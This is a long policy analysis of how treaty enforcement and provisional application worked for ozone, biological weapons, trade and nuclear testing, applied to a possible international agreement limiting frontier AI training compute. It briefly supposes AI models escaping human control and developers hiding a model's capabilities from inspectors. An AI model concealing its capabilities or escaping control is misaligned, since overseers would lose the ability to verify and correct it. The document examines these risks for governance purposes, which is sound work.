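Whether a convention changes behaviour is a separate question from whether it leads to enforceable rules. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* compared cigarette consumption after 2003 with a forecast based on earlier trends. Global consumption was already falling, and the convention did not significantly change the rate of decline. The comparison doesn't show whether a stricter treaty would have done better or whether countries would have agreed to one.

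The Baltic and the Mediterranean allow a closer comparison between a single convention and a framework. In 1974 the Baltic countries adopted one convention that covered pollution from both land and ships, and its rules took effect about six years later. The Mediterranean countries adopted a framework in 1976 and added a protocol on pollution from land in 1980. The protocol took effect about seven years after the framework was adopted. The Baltic had fewer states and a smaller gap between rich and poor, which should have made agreement easier, so the framework may have caused little or no delay. Neither set of rules included penalties for governments that broke them.

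## Why did postponed enforcement arrive for ozone but not for biological weapons?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits gases that destroy the ozone layer, began without a procedure for handling violations, but its parties had one in place by 1992. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 began without any means of verification and still has none as of December 2026. The treaties differ in how much governments postponed and in what they were trying to control.

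### What the ozone negotiators did not postpone

The protocol grew out of the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which did not limit any gases. Governments had wanted to attach a protocol on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. But the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to restrict aerosols, while the European Community preferred to cap production capacity, and each side favoured the kind of rule it already had at home. When governments adopted the convention in March 1985, they asked the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to restart the protocol talks and aim to finish by 1987.

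Two months later, British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. Formal talks resumed in December 1986, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol nine months after that.

The text set exact limits. Industrial countries had to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years. Each party also had to report its production, imports and exports every year, so that the others could calculate whether it was within its limit.

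The negotiators also settled how to treat countries that stayed out. The original *Article 4*, as published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, required each party to ban imports of the controlled gases from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force. From 1993, developing countries in the protocol could not export the gases to non-parties. The parties had three years to list products containing the gases, so that they could ban imports of those products from non-parties too.

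Industrial countries could still export to non-parties, but from 1993 those exports counted towards the exporter's consumption limit. A country's consumption is normally its production plus imports minus exports. Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of CFCs, exports 30 and imports none. Its consumption is 70 tonnes if the buyer is a party but 100 tonnes if the buyer is a non-party, which might put the exporter over its limit. Countries that stayed outside the protocol therefore found the gases harder to buy as well as harder to sell.

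The negotiators postponed the procedure for judging violations. Article 8 required the parties to approve one at their first meeting. They missed that deadline and instead set up a group of legal experts in 1989. At their second meeting, in 1990, they adopted an interim procedure and asked the experts to keep working, according to UNEP (1991). A year later, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision III/2*, they asked for a list of "advisory and conciliatory measures". They adopted the final procedure and a list of possible responses to a violation in 1992, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/5*.

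The delay did little harm because the obligations tightened gradually. The freeze began in 1989, but no country had to cut its consumption until 1993, so the final procedure was ready before the first reductions were due. A ban on very large AI training runs would not give governments that much time if a single forbidden run could be dangerous.

### A mild procedure with money behind it

An Implementation Committee of ten elected parties considers suspected violations. A case can start with a complaint from another party, a problem the secretariat notices in the data, or an admission by the country itself. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV*, an accused party normally has three months to reply. The committee looks for an "amicable solution" and can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. It then makes recommendations to the meeting of all parties, which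 decides what to do.

Under the ozone procedure, a party involved in a case cannot help write or adopt the committee's recommendations on it, even if it sits on the committee. In that respect this otherwise mild procedure is stricter than the MIRI draft, which gives the United States and China vetoes.

Possible responses to a violation range from assistance and warnings to suspending a party's rights under the protocol, including its rights to trade and funding.

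The negotiators had also left funding for later. The preamble, in the copy published by FCDO (1990), acknowledged that developing countries needed special provision, but the 1987 text created no fund, and China and India stayed out. In 1990 the industrial countries agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs of switching to safer chemicals. They promised $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund arrived quickly because the existing parties wanted China and India to join, and both countries could refuse.

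Russia tested the procedure in 1995, when it told the other parties that it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The committee recommended international aid on condition that Russia supply better information about its plans. The parties also restricted Russia's CFC exports, over its objection. Donors later paid to close the factories, and Russia ended production in 2000, about five years late. Victor, a political scientist who reviewed the procedure's first six years, concluded that the committee had played a central role in managing such cases.

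Russia had admitted the problem, though, and it needed the aid. A government hiding a valuable AI project would have neither reason to cooperate.

### Did a ready draft speed up the Kigali Amendment?

Chatham House credits the ready draft of the Kigali Amendment with "a faster global agreement on protecting the ozone layer". The 2016 amendment covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which manufacturers adopted to replace CFCs. HFCs do almost no damage to the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Some governments argued for years that an ozone treaty was the wrong place to deal with them.

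Micronesia and Mauritius made the first proposal in the spring of 2009. The United States, Canada and Mexico submitted theirs that September and revised it in later years. India, the Gulf states and others resisted formal negotiations until November 2015, when the parties agreed in Dubai to work towards an amendment the following year. They adopted it in October 2016, about seven years after the first proposals.

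No draft could have shortened the years in which governments refused to negotiate, so it is fairer to count only the time they took once they were willing, which was about eleven months. The Montreal Protocol had taken nine months of formal talks without an agreed draft. The comparison is rough because many more countries took part in 2016, but it does not suggest that the early drafts saved much time.

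The parties also had to rework the drafts. By 2015 there were four competing proposals, and the final compromise gave developing countries two timetables. China had to freeze its consumption in 2024, while India and the Gulf states have until 2028. The early texts probably helped governments understand the options, but they did not settle the terms that had held up agreement.

Kigali is an even weaker precedent for postponing enforcement, because its negotiators were amending a treaty that already had enforcement. Governments had been reporting data for more than two decades, the committee had an established way of handling violations, and the Multilateral Fund could pay for new equipment. The parties extended all of this to HFCs. They delayed the trade bans for HFCs until 2033, but they had already extended import bans to other gases, which the UNEP Ozone Secretariat lists in the amended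 Article 4. An AI treaty adopted in a crisis would have nothing similar to build on unless governments had created it beforehand.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. A government that suspects a violation can consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a response. A British draft of 1969 would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints, but the final text left out this power.

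The Biological Weapons Convention also did not commit its parties to adding verification later. The only further negotiations it committed them to were on chemical weapons. The ozone parties had an instruction and a deadline, even if they missed it, while the parties to the convention first had to persuade each other to reopen the subject.

In 1972, postponing enforcement for biological weapons seemed tolerable to many governments because they thought states would have little reason to cheat to get weapons they did not want. President Nixon had already ended the American programme, and officials doubted that the weapons had much military use.

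The Soviet Union, one of the Biological Weapons Convention's main sponsors, greatly expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing and hid much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site. A senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989 and described the programme, and Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

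The convention failed for nearly two decades against one of the countries that mattered most. Inspectors might not have found every laboratory, but with the right to visit Sverdlovsk soon after the outbreak, they would have made the cover story much harder to maintain.

In 1991 the parties asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study ways to check compliance. The experts examined 21 measures, including declarations, satellite surveillance and inspections. They reported in 1993 that no single measure would be enough but that combinations could be useful. The parties then set up the Ad Hoc Group, which began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995.

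By spring 2001, the group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under it, governments would declare certain laboratories and factories, receive visits to check the declarations, and allow investigations of suspected violations. A new international organisation would run the system.

### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001, two days after the group opened its last session, the United States rejected both the draft and further efforts to negotiate one (Rissanen, 2001, *United States Rejects Protocol*). It would not support the text "even with changes", according to the Arms Control Association.

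Donald Mahley, who led the American delegation, argued that the draft protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would endanger national security and confidential business information (Mahley 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*). The equipment that makes vaccines can also grow germs for weapons, and a great many sites have it. A cheating government could leave its weapons laboratory off its list of declared sites and invite inspectors to an innocent factory. The visits might also expose American defences against biological attack or a drug company's trade secrets. American officials also worried that the protocol would undermine export controls, which several developing countries wanted to loosen.

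Supporters replied that the protocol could be useful without proving compliance. If a defector or satellite image contradicted a country's declaration, other governments would have a specific claim to challenge, and investigations could cover undeclared sites. Supporters also noted that inspectors already visited commercial plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose rules let the host protect secrets. Critics of the US rejection complained that the United States had helped weaken the proposed visits and then rejected the protocol for being weak.

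The American objections were harder to satisfy together than separately, because more intrusive visits would have caught more violations but also exposed more secrets. The US government evidently believed that no version of the visits would catch enough violations to justify the exposure. That September, *The New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts, partly to see whether anyone would notice. The project supported the American claim that such sites are hard to find, but it also gave other governments a reason to suspect that the United States was protecting secret work of its own.

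The United States may not have been the only obstacle. Other governments were refusing to accept a text until they won concessions, so the talks might have stalled even without the American announcement, though the announcement made it impossible to find out.

A few weeks later, anthrax sent through the US mail killed five people. The public was frightened and a nearly complete treaty was available, which is close to the situation that advocates of pre-drafted agreements have in mind. Instead of reviving the protocol, the United States proposed that countries strengthen their own criminal laws, and in December it tried to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The source of the anthrax partly explains this. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at an American government laboratory, and a treaty for inspecting foreign states would have offered little protection against him. But the attacks also didn't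 remove the objections to inspection. A ready text is of limited use if a government that must consent to it has already decided that its main provisions are harmful.

### Another working group

For the next two decades, the parties held regular meetings but did not negotiate a verification system. The latest effort began at the 2022 review conference, when they created a working group that could consider "possible legally binding measures" (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*). Verification was one of the group's seven subjects, and every decision required consensus.

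By the end of August 2026, the group had used 55 of its 60 days of substantive talks. Delegations had agreed at least provisionally on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group was further from success than that figure suggests, because a government can withdraw its agreement to any paragraph if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the section on verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes controls on transfers of biological materials and technology as especially contested.

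Even if governments had agreed, there would still have been no inspectors. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommended creating another group to develop verification measures, again by consensus. That group would report to the review conference after next, which governments expect to hold in 2032, sixty years after the convention opened for signature. In August 2026, the chairman suggested that governments might find a way to carry out parts of the report at next year's conference. The proposal for a verification group was still under negotiation, and delegates had agreed on most of what the group would discuss.

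The 2022 review conference had asked the existing group to develop "specific and effective measures" on verification. After four years, the parties were close to agreeing on the 2025 draft, which would give a successor group the very similar task of developing "concrete compliance and verification measures".

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". The last five days of talks opened on 7 December 2026 with a message from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who noted that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

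### Where frontier AI fits

The table compares five conditions that might explain the different results.

| Condition | Ozone | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes for the banned activity | Other chemicals could do the same jobs | Nothing equivalent for a government that wanted the weapons | Smaller or specialised models for many uses, but not for a strategic lead |
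| Producers | A small number of chemical companies | Many laboratories and factories with suitable equipment | A few leading developers, with others following |
| Detection | Gases in the air and large factories | Small sites and ordinary equipment | Large data centres, but hidden software research |
| Military value | Very little | High enough for the Soviet Union to cheat | High |
| Penalty for staying outside | Restricted trade | None in the convention | None yet, though access to chips could become one |

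Substitutes made the ozone limits much easier to accept. Fewer than twenty companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, which made about a quarter, supported international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell the replacements. An AI company might similarly sell specialised models that stayed below a training limit. But those models would not satisfy a government that wants the most capable military or research system in the world.

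AI has few leading developers, an advantage that biological arms control lacks. Inspectors could visit every company able to carry out a frontier training run, but not every laboratory with a fermenter. This advantage could shrink as chips spread and algorithms improve.

Violations of an AI agreement would be harder to detect than violations of the ozone treaty. Satellites can find large data centres but cannot show what the chips are computing, whereas CFCs spread through the atmosphere, so monitors can detect them from other countries. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and others reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas that countries should have stopped making, had risen since 2012. Scientists later used measurements from Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the discovery. A secret AI project could be stopped in the same way only if its data centre,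 electricity use or chip purchases revealed it.

The biggest difference between ozone and biological weapons may be what a country gains by acting alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the country had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion, so it had little reason to cheat even if others did. A government that gives up a useful weapon while its rival keeps one is in a much worse position.

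Frontier AI could resemble either case, depending on what leaders believe about the danger. If they expect their own country's next model to escape human control, stopping helps them even if nobody else stops. If they mainly expect it to give them a military advantage, they will want assurance that their rival has stopped too. A crisis could hasten deferred inspections by shifting leaders from the second belief to the first, but it could also convince them that they need to get the most powerful model first.

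Trade restrictions are the part of the ozone model that AI negotiators could most easily copy. A treaty could restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to countries outside it. Like the trade penalty that Robert Trager and others proposed, this would mainly pressure countries that import the technology. The effect on China would depend on how well Chinese companies could replace foreign suppliers.

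### Why two cases are not enough

All five conditions in the table favoured ozone and worked against biological weapons, so comparing the two treaties cannot show which condition mattered most. The treaties' rules also favoured ozone. The ozone treaty instructed its parties to create a procedure and let them adopt decisions over one government's objection, while the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention started without such an instruction and now need consensus. Better rules might have helped the parties to the Convention, or governments may have accepted strong rules for ozone because they had less to lose.

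Chemical weapons also had military value, and civilian factories could make their ingredients, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors and restricts trade with countries outside it. So military value does not always make verification impossible. But chemical weapons usually require larger quantities of material, which may make a serious programme easier to find. Governments also agreed on inspections together with the convention's main obligations, after long negotiations, rather than adding them later.

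More than 160 parties have joined the Kigali Amendment even though its restrictions on trade with non-parties will not begin until 2033. Immediate trade penalties were therefore unnecessary in this case, although the prospect of future ones may have influenced governments, and many also wanted money from the Multilateral Fund.

Frontier AI combines a small number of identifiable producers with very high military value, which neither ozone nor biological weapons does. Nuclear weapons are a closer match, and for those, governments set deadlines for negotiating safeguards rather than relying entirely on later goodwill.

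## What can provisional application do before a treaty is in force?

The ozone treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention entered into force within about three years, and governments argued about the missing enforcement afterwards. An AI agreement adopted in a crisis might take longer, because one slow legislature could delay it. Provisional application lets governments carry out all or part of a treaty before it enters into force. Governments have used it to start inspections within weeks, but they have also used it to put off ratification for decades.

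### A binding promise without ratification

Under Article 25 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states apply a treaty, or part of one, provisionally if the treaty provides for it or they agree to it in some other way. A state can stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to join the treaty, unless the states have agreed otherwise.

These rules leave out a lot of detail, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, filled in with its *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021). The guide isn't binding, but it mostly describes existing law, and the UN General Assembly (2021) brought it to governments' attention. States can agree to apply a treaty early through a separate treaty, a conference decision, or a declaration that the other states accept. So if the drafters of an AI agreement forgot to include a clause on provisional application,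 governments could add one in a short side agreement.

A provisionally applied treaty is legally binding. A state that breaks it is responsible under international law and can't use its own laws as an excuse. Governments worried about their domestic law can write limits into the agreement at the start. The International Law Commission also notes that monitoring bodies can work during this period, so verification could begin before the treaty is in force.

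A state can easily leave a provisionally applied treaty, however. The Commission considered requiring the notice period that normally applies when a state withdraws from a treaty with no exit clause, but decided against it. A state that leaves remains liable for what it did before.

The table shows how a government's position changes if an AI treaty requires it to register its large chip clusters.

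| Status of the treaty | What the government must do | How it can get out |
|---|---|---|
| A draft that nobody has adopted | Nothing | It has nothing to leave |
| Signed, awaiting ratification | Avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, for instance by moving chips to hidden sites | Make clear that it won't join |
| Provisionally applied | Register its clusters now | Give notice that it won't join, with immediate effect unless the parties agreed otherwise |
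| In force | Register its clusters | Follow the treaty's withdrawal clause |

A government that had only signed could respect its duty of restraint without showing an inspector anything.

### Forty-eight years of temporary trade rules

In October 1947, eight governments, including the United States, Britain and France, signed a protocol to apply the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) provisionally from January 1948. They wanted the tariff cuts they had just negotiated to take effect quickly. They also expected a new International Trade Organization to take over most of the rules soon.

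They applied the tariff cuts in full. But they promised to follow many of the other rules, including those on domestic taxes, only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation", according to the text in the WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement*. The negotiators intended each government to do whatever it could without asking its legislature to change the law. Brazil, for example, could keep a 1945 law that taxed imports more heavily than local goods, because only its Congress could amend it.

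The US Congress never approved the charter of the International Trade Organization, and the temporary protocol lasted until the end of 1995, a year after the WTO was created. The exceptions for existing laws lasted too. An American law from 1891 protected domestic printers by restricting imports of certain books. In 1976 Congress set it to expire in 1982, but later extended it. A GATT panel ruled in 1984 that the exception was a "one-way street", meaning that a country could bring an old law closer to the trade rules but couldn't then move it back.

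GATT is the best evidence that provisional application can support serious cooperation. Governments cut tariffs and brought disputes to panels under rules that never formally entered into force. Any of them could leave on sixty days' notice, yet the WTO lists only four that did, all by 1953. Members had good reason to stay, because a country that left risked losing its partners' tariff cuts. An AI agreement would need a comparable benefit to keep its members, and it would be more fragile, because the departure of either the United States or China could end it.

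The exception for existing laws would also do more damage in an AI agreement than it did in GATT. GATT could function despite a few protectionist statutes, but a law that kept foreign inspectors out of private data centres would block most of the verification. If negotiators had to accept such an exception, they could at least copy the one-way rule, so that a government that opened a group of data centres to inspectors could not close them again.

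### What Russia owed under a treaty it never ratified

In 1994, Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy. It never ratified the treaty, but each signatory had agreed to apply it provisionally as far as this was "not inconsistent with its constitution, laws or regulations".

From 2003 the Russian authorities made tax demands of more than $24 billion on Yukos, then one of the country's largest oil companies. They auctioned its main production business, and Yukos went bankrupt in 2006. Three shareholders took Russia to arbitration in The Hague, arguing that it had expropriated their investment. The arbitrators decided in 2009 that they had jurisdiction, and in 2014 they awarded the shareholders about $50 billion. They had reduced the damages by a quarter because Yukos had committed some tax fraud, according to the chronology in the High Court of Justice's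 *Hulley Enterprises Ltd v. The Russian Federation* (2026).

Much of the litigation that followed was about the exception for domestic law. Russia argued that the exception suspended any treaty provision that conflicted with its law. The District Court of The Hague set the awards aside in 2016, holding that the arbitrators had no jurisdiction, but an appeal court restored them in 2020. As the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021) recounts, the appeal court held that a signatory was excused only if its law ruled out provisional application for certain provisions or types of provision. On that reading, a law that stopped foreign arbitrators from deciding tax disputes would not suspend an arbitration clause if the government could still apply the clause provisionally. The appeal court also thought that Russia would lose even on its own reading.

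In 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's objections to jurisdiction but referred its allegation that the shareholders had committed fraud during the arbitration to a court in Amsterdam, which decided that Russia had raised it too late. The Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last Dutch appeal in October 2025. AP (2025) reported that the court called its decision "a definitive end" to the legal battle over the award. By then Russia owed more than $65 billion, including interest, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025).

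The shareholders still have to collect the money. In March 2026 the English High Court ruled that they were entitled to judgment for the full damages plus interest (quoted in Transnational Dispute Management, *Hulley Enterprises Limited v The Russian Federation*, 2026). Russia appealed, and by late October the Court of Appeal had ordered it to put up nearly £1 million as security, citing a "real risk" that it would refuse to pay if it lost (Law360, *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*). In Washington, a federal judge was considering whether to pause a similar suit until an appeals court had decided a related case (Law360, *Pause Mulled In $50B Yukos, Russia Award Case*).

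So provisional application can create very large liabilities, and a government can't escape them by leaving later. Russia's notice in August 2009 that it would not join the treaty did not stop the awards. But twelve years after the final awards, the shareholders are still in court, so a binding obligation doesn't guarantee prompt enforcement. They had the right to bring claims as private investors and the prospect of seizing Russian assets abroad, advantages that an AI treaty might not provide.

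Yukos may make governments more cautious about provisional application. A finance ministry that remembers the case will want to exclude arbitration or add a broad exception for domestic law. But an exception of that kind led to a long dispute in Yukos. The shareholders began their case in 2004, and the Dutch courts didn't settle what the exception meant until 2021. An AI agreement would be safer with a list of the articles that apply early. The Arms Trade Treaty does something similar by letting a state declare that it will apply the central rules on arms exports before the treaty is in force for it.

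### Inspectors in Syria

In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. On 14 September, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention would not take effect for Syria until thirty days later, but the Syrian government declared that it would apply the convention immediately.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no clause on provisional application, and its negotiators never discussed one. When Syria declared that it would apply the convention provisionally, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, treated the declaration as a request and had it forwarded to the other parties. None objected. The International Law Commission's guide cites Syria as an example of provisional application by declaration, but the example fits slightly awkwardly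 because the guide requires the other states to accept expressly. The lack of express acceptance hardly mattered in practice, because on 27 September the OPCW's council approved a schedule for inspection and destruction, and the UN Security Council endorsed it the same day.

Inspectors arrived on 1 October, two weeks before the convention entered into force for Syria. By the end of the month, Syria had put its declared production equipment out of use. It handed over the last of its declared chemicals in June 2014.

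This is about as fast as verification can start, but provisional application saved only thirty days. The speed came mostly from the threat of force, an agreement between the United States and Russia, and an organisation that already had trained inspectors and sixteen years of experience. If governments applied an AI treaty provisionally the week after a disaster, they would have no inspectors to send unless they had set up an inspectorate beforehand.

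Quick inspections also missed part of the programme. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine in attacks after 2013, and for years the organisation reported gaps in Syria's declarations. A government that accepts inspectors under threat may show them most of what it has and hide the rest.

### Monitoring a test ban that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. States began signing it in September 1996, but it takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

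The signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began building its verification system without applying the treaty provisionally. Two months after it opened for signature, they passed a resolution creating a Preparatory Commission to build the system, so that it would be ready if the treaty ever took effect. The commission now runs most of a planned network of 337 stations and laboratories, which detect vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the air and sea, and radioactive particles. It shares the data with the signatories. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. Russia kept its stations running even after it withdrew its ratification.

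On-site inspections can't begin until the treaty is in force, because each one needs at least 30 votes from a 51-member executive council that won't exist before then. The commission has trained inspectors and held large exercises in Kazakhstan and Jordan, but it has no right to investigate a real suspicion.

This gap became important in February 2026, when the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020. China denied it. The commission's head said the network had not detected anything consistent with a nuclear test explosion, but a very small explosion might be too weak for it to identify. An on-site inspection soon after the alleged test might have found evidence either way.

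For AI, a preparatory commission is probably a better model than full provisional application. It could define what counts as a large chip cluster, test monitoring equipment, train inspectors at data centres whose owners volunteer, and draft the access rules. Governments would not have to limit their training runs meanwhile. But the test-ban monitoring network can work from a distance because explosions send signals across borders. An AI commission would need access to data centres much sooner, and its powers would end at about the same point as the test-ban commission's.

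### Does an early start weaken the pressure to ratify?

A government that already gets most of what it wants from a treaty has less reason to spend political effort on ratifying it. GATT looks like an example. Its members considered moving to permanent application several times, and in 1955 they agreed that a country could do so and keep its old laws, but they continued to apply GATT provisionally for another forty years. According to the International Law Commission, governments have also extended some commodity agreements that had never entered into force, on products such as tropical timber.

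It is hard to tell how much of this delay provisional application caused. American opponents of the International Trade Organization objected to its charter for reasons unrelated to GATT's early start. The US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999 for several reasons, including doubts about verification. The treaty's monitoring network has improved greatly since then, but the Senate has not voted again. So early verification doesn't reliably bring ratification closer, even when it answers one of the main objections.

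Provisional application has worked better as a short interim measure. The 1990 treaty limiting tanks, artillery and other conventional weapons in Europe was delayed after the Soviet Union broke up because the new states had not finished ratifying it. In July 1992 the parties, most of which had already ratified, agreed to apply it provisionally for up to 120 days. Inspections began during that period, and the treaty entered into force in November.

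In the earlier break-even calculation, provisional inspections might, for example, raise the yearly value of the unenforced agreement from 4 to 6. Starting early would then be worthwhile unless the inspections also made governments so complacent that the yearly chance of full enforcement fell from the break-even 24% to about 12% or lower. Drafters could reduce this risk by withholding something both governments want, such as access to advanced chips, until the treaty is in force.

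### What Washington and Beijing could apply

The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, but it accepts much of it as customary law. Presidents have applied treaties provisionally when they already had the legal authority to carry them out. They need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, so provisional application is especially attractive to them.

In 1994 the United States and China began provisionally applying an agreement on deep-sea mining. China ratified it in 1996. The US Senate never voted on it, and when the period for provisional membership ended in 1998, the United States lost its place in the organisation that regulates the mining. An AI agreement could easily follow the same course, with China becoming a full party and the United States taking part only until provisional application ended.

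Without Congress, a US president could probably name a contact point for AI accidents, share information the government already holds, open some federally owned data centres to foreign visitors, and restrict chip exports to countries outside the agreement. The president's power to get information from private companies is less certain. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to order developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which shows how quickly a new administration can undo this sort of commitment.

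Compulsory inspections of private developers would almost certainly need a new law. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law on inspecting private plants until October 1998, and that law requires a warrant if the owner refuses entry. A training limit could also conflict with the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, which forbids the executive to commit the country to militarily significant limits on its armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress. Lawyers could argue about whether an AI model is an armament, but a limit that covered military models would invite a challenge under the act.

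If China's leaders wanted the agreement, they could ratify it quickly and would have little need for provisional application. Under China's 1990 law on treaties, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, including those that conflict with existing Chinese law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, can approve many others. An agreement that allowed foreign inspections of AI developers would probably go to the Standing Committee, since inspections would touch on national security and on Chinese rules about giving data to foreign authorities. The committee usually meets every two months and rarely opposes the leadership.

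The legal limits therefore matter most on the American side. China should consider them when it weighs an American promise, because a president could apply an agreement for a year and a successor could end it with one letter. The treaty should at least replace the default rule with a notice period. Sixty days was enough for GATT, but a developer could complete a dangerous training run in that time. The period should be long enough for the other side to notice and respond.

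Some parts of an AI agreement fit these constraints well. Incident reporting is the easiest, and the 1986 convention on notifying nuclear accidents has a clause for applying it provisionally. A technical body could start work on the day of signature. Governments could begin registering chip clusters, starting with those they own or already have the power to ask about. Early registration would close much of the four-month gap in the MIRI draft between the start of the training limits and the deadline for the chip registers.

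A training limit is poorly suited to provisional application, because an American president might lack the authority to impose it, and either government could use the provisional period to learn about the other's facilities and then leave. It would be better to start the registers and trial inspections provisionally and begin the limit once both countries have ratified the treaty. If the danger is too urgent to wait for ratification, the two governments could announce a temporary pause as a political commitment, but each would then depend on its own intelligence to know whether the other had stopped.

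## Should AI capability thresholds be fixed before they can be verified?

Drafters can write a capability threshold into a treaty long before anyone can check it. For a limit on training compute, they should probably set a provisional number and a counting method at the start, because models could improve enormously while governments argued over what the number should be. They have a better case for postponing some of the verification technology. Inspectors could start counting chips as soon as governments let them in, but tamper-proof monitoring devices still need years of work.

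### What inspectors would have to establish

A threshold can apply to what goes into a model, usually compute, or to what the model can do.

In the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that inspectors verifying a compute limit must locate the AI chips and then establish that nobody is using them for a large training run. They prefer tracking the chips to searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites.

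If the threshold is a capability, inspectors need to know that they are testing the model the developer actually trained, that the test is sound, and that the developer isn't hiding what the model can do. They also need to rule out undisclosed models, because a country could submit a weak model for testing while training a stronger one elsewhere. A limit on capabilities therefore requires most of the same chip tracking as a limit on compute.

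Inspectors can count compute during a training run and stop the run before it reaches the limit. But many capabilities become clear only after training, when the dangerous model already exists. Capability thresholds therefore work better for rules on using or releasing a model than for a ban on creating one.

Verifying that a state complies with a rule doesn't show that the rule is a good one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that even if a state proved that a model used fewer than a set number of operations or scored below a set mark, someone would still have to show that this made the model safe enough.

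### A fixed number gets looser

Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². These limits are low enough that existing models exceed even the higher one. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released that August, took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose cautious numbers because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

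The draft also forbids anyone to keep more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in about a week but would need about two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴. A single cluster of the permitted size could therefore break the monitoring rule quickly, but it couldn't complete a prohibited run in a reasonable time unless it was combined with other clusters.

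Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit because developers can get more from the same compute. Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continues, then t months after a treaty sets a limit of C operations, a developer can legally train a model that would have required

C × 2^(t/8)

operations with the original methods. After two years, 10²⁴ operations would do the work of 8 × 10²⁴. That is more than either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B used. To keep the rule as strict as it was at the start, governments would have to lower the limit to 1.25 × 10²³.

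How developers divide their compute between training stages also matters. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, while later stages often use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers. The research group Epoch AI notes that these techniques turn compute into capability at different rates, so two models with the same total compute can differ greatly in capability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that AI laws relied on the assumption that larger pretraining runs would produce more advanced AI, just when progress in pretraining seemed to be stalling. That progress has since sped up, but developers have also gained much from reinforcement learning, so Caputo was right to worry about rules that track only one stage.

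A treaty therefore needs to specify which training compute counts toward the limit, as well as the limit itself. If the United States counted only pretraining and China also counted reinforcement learning, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow the United States more total training compute than China.

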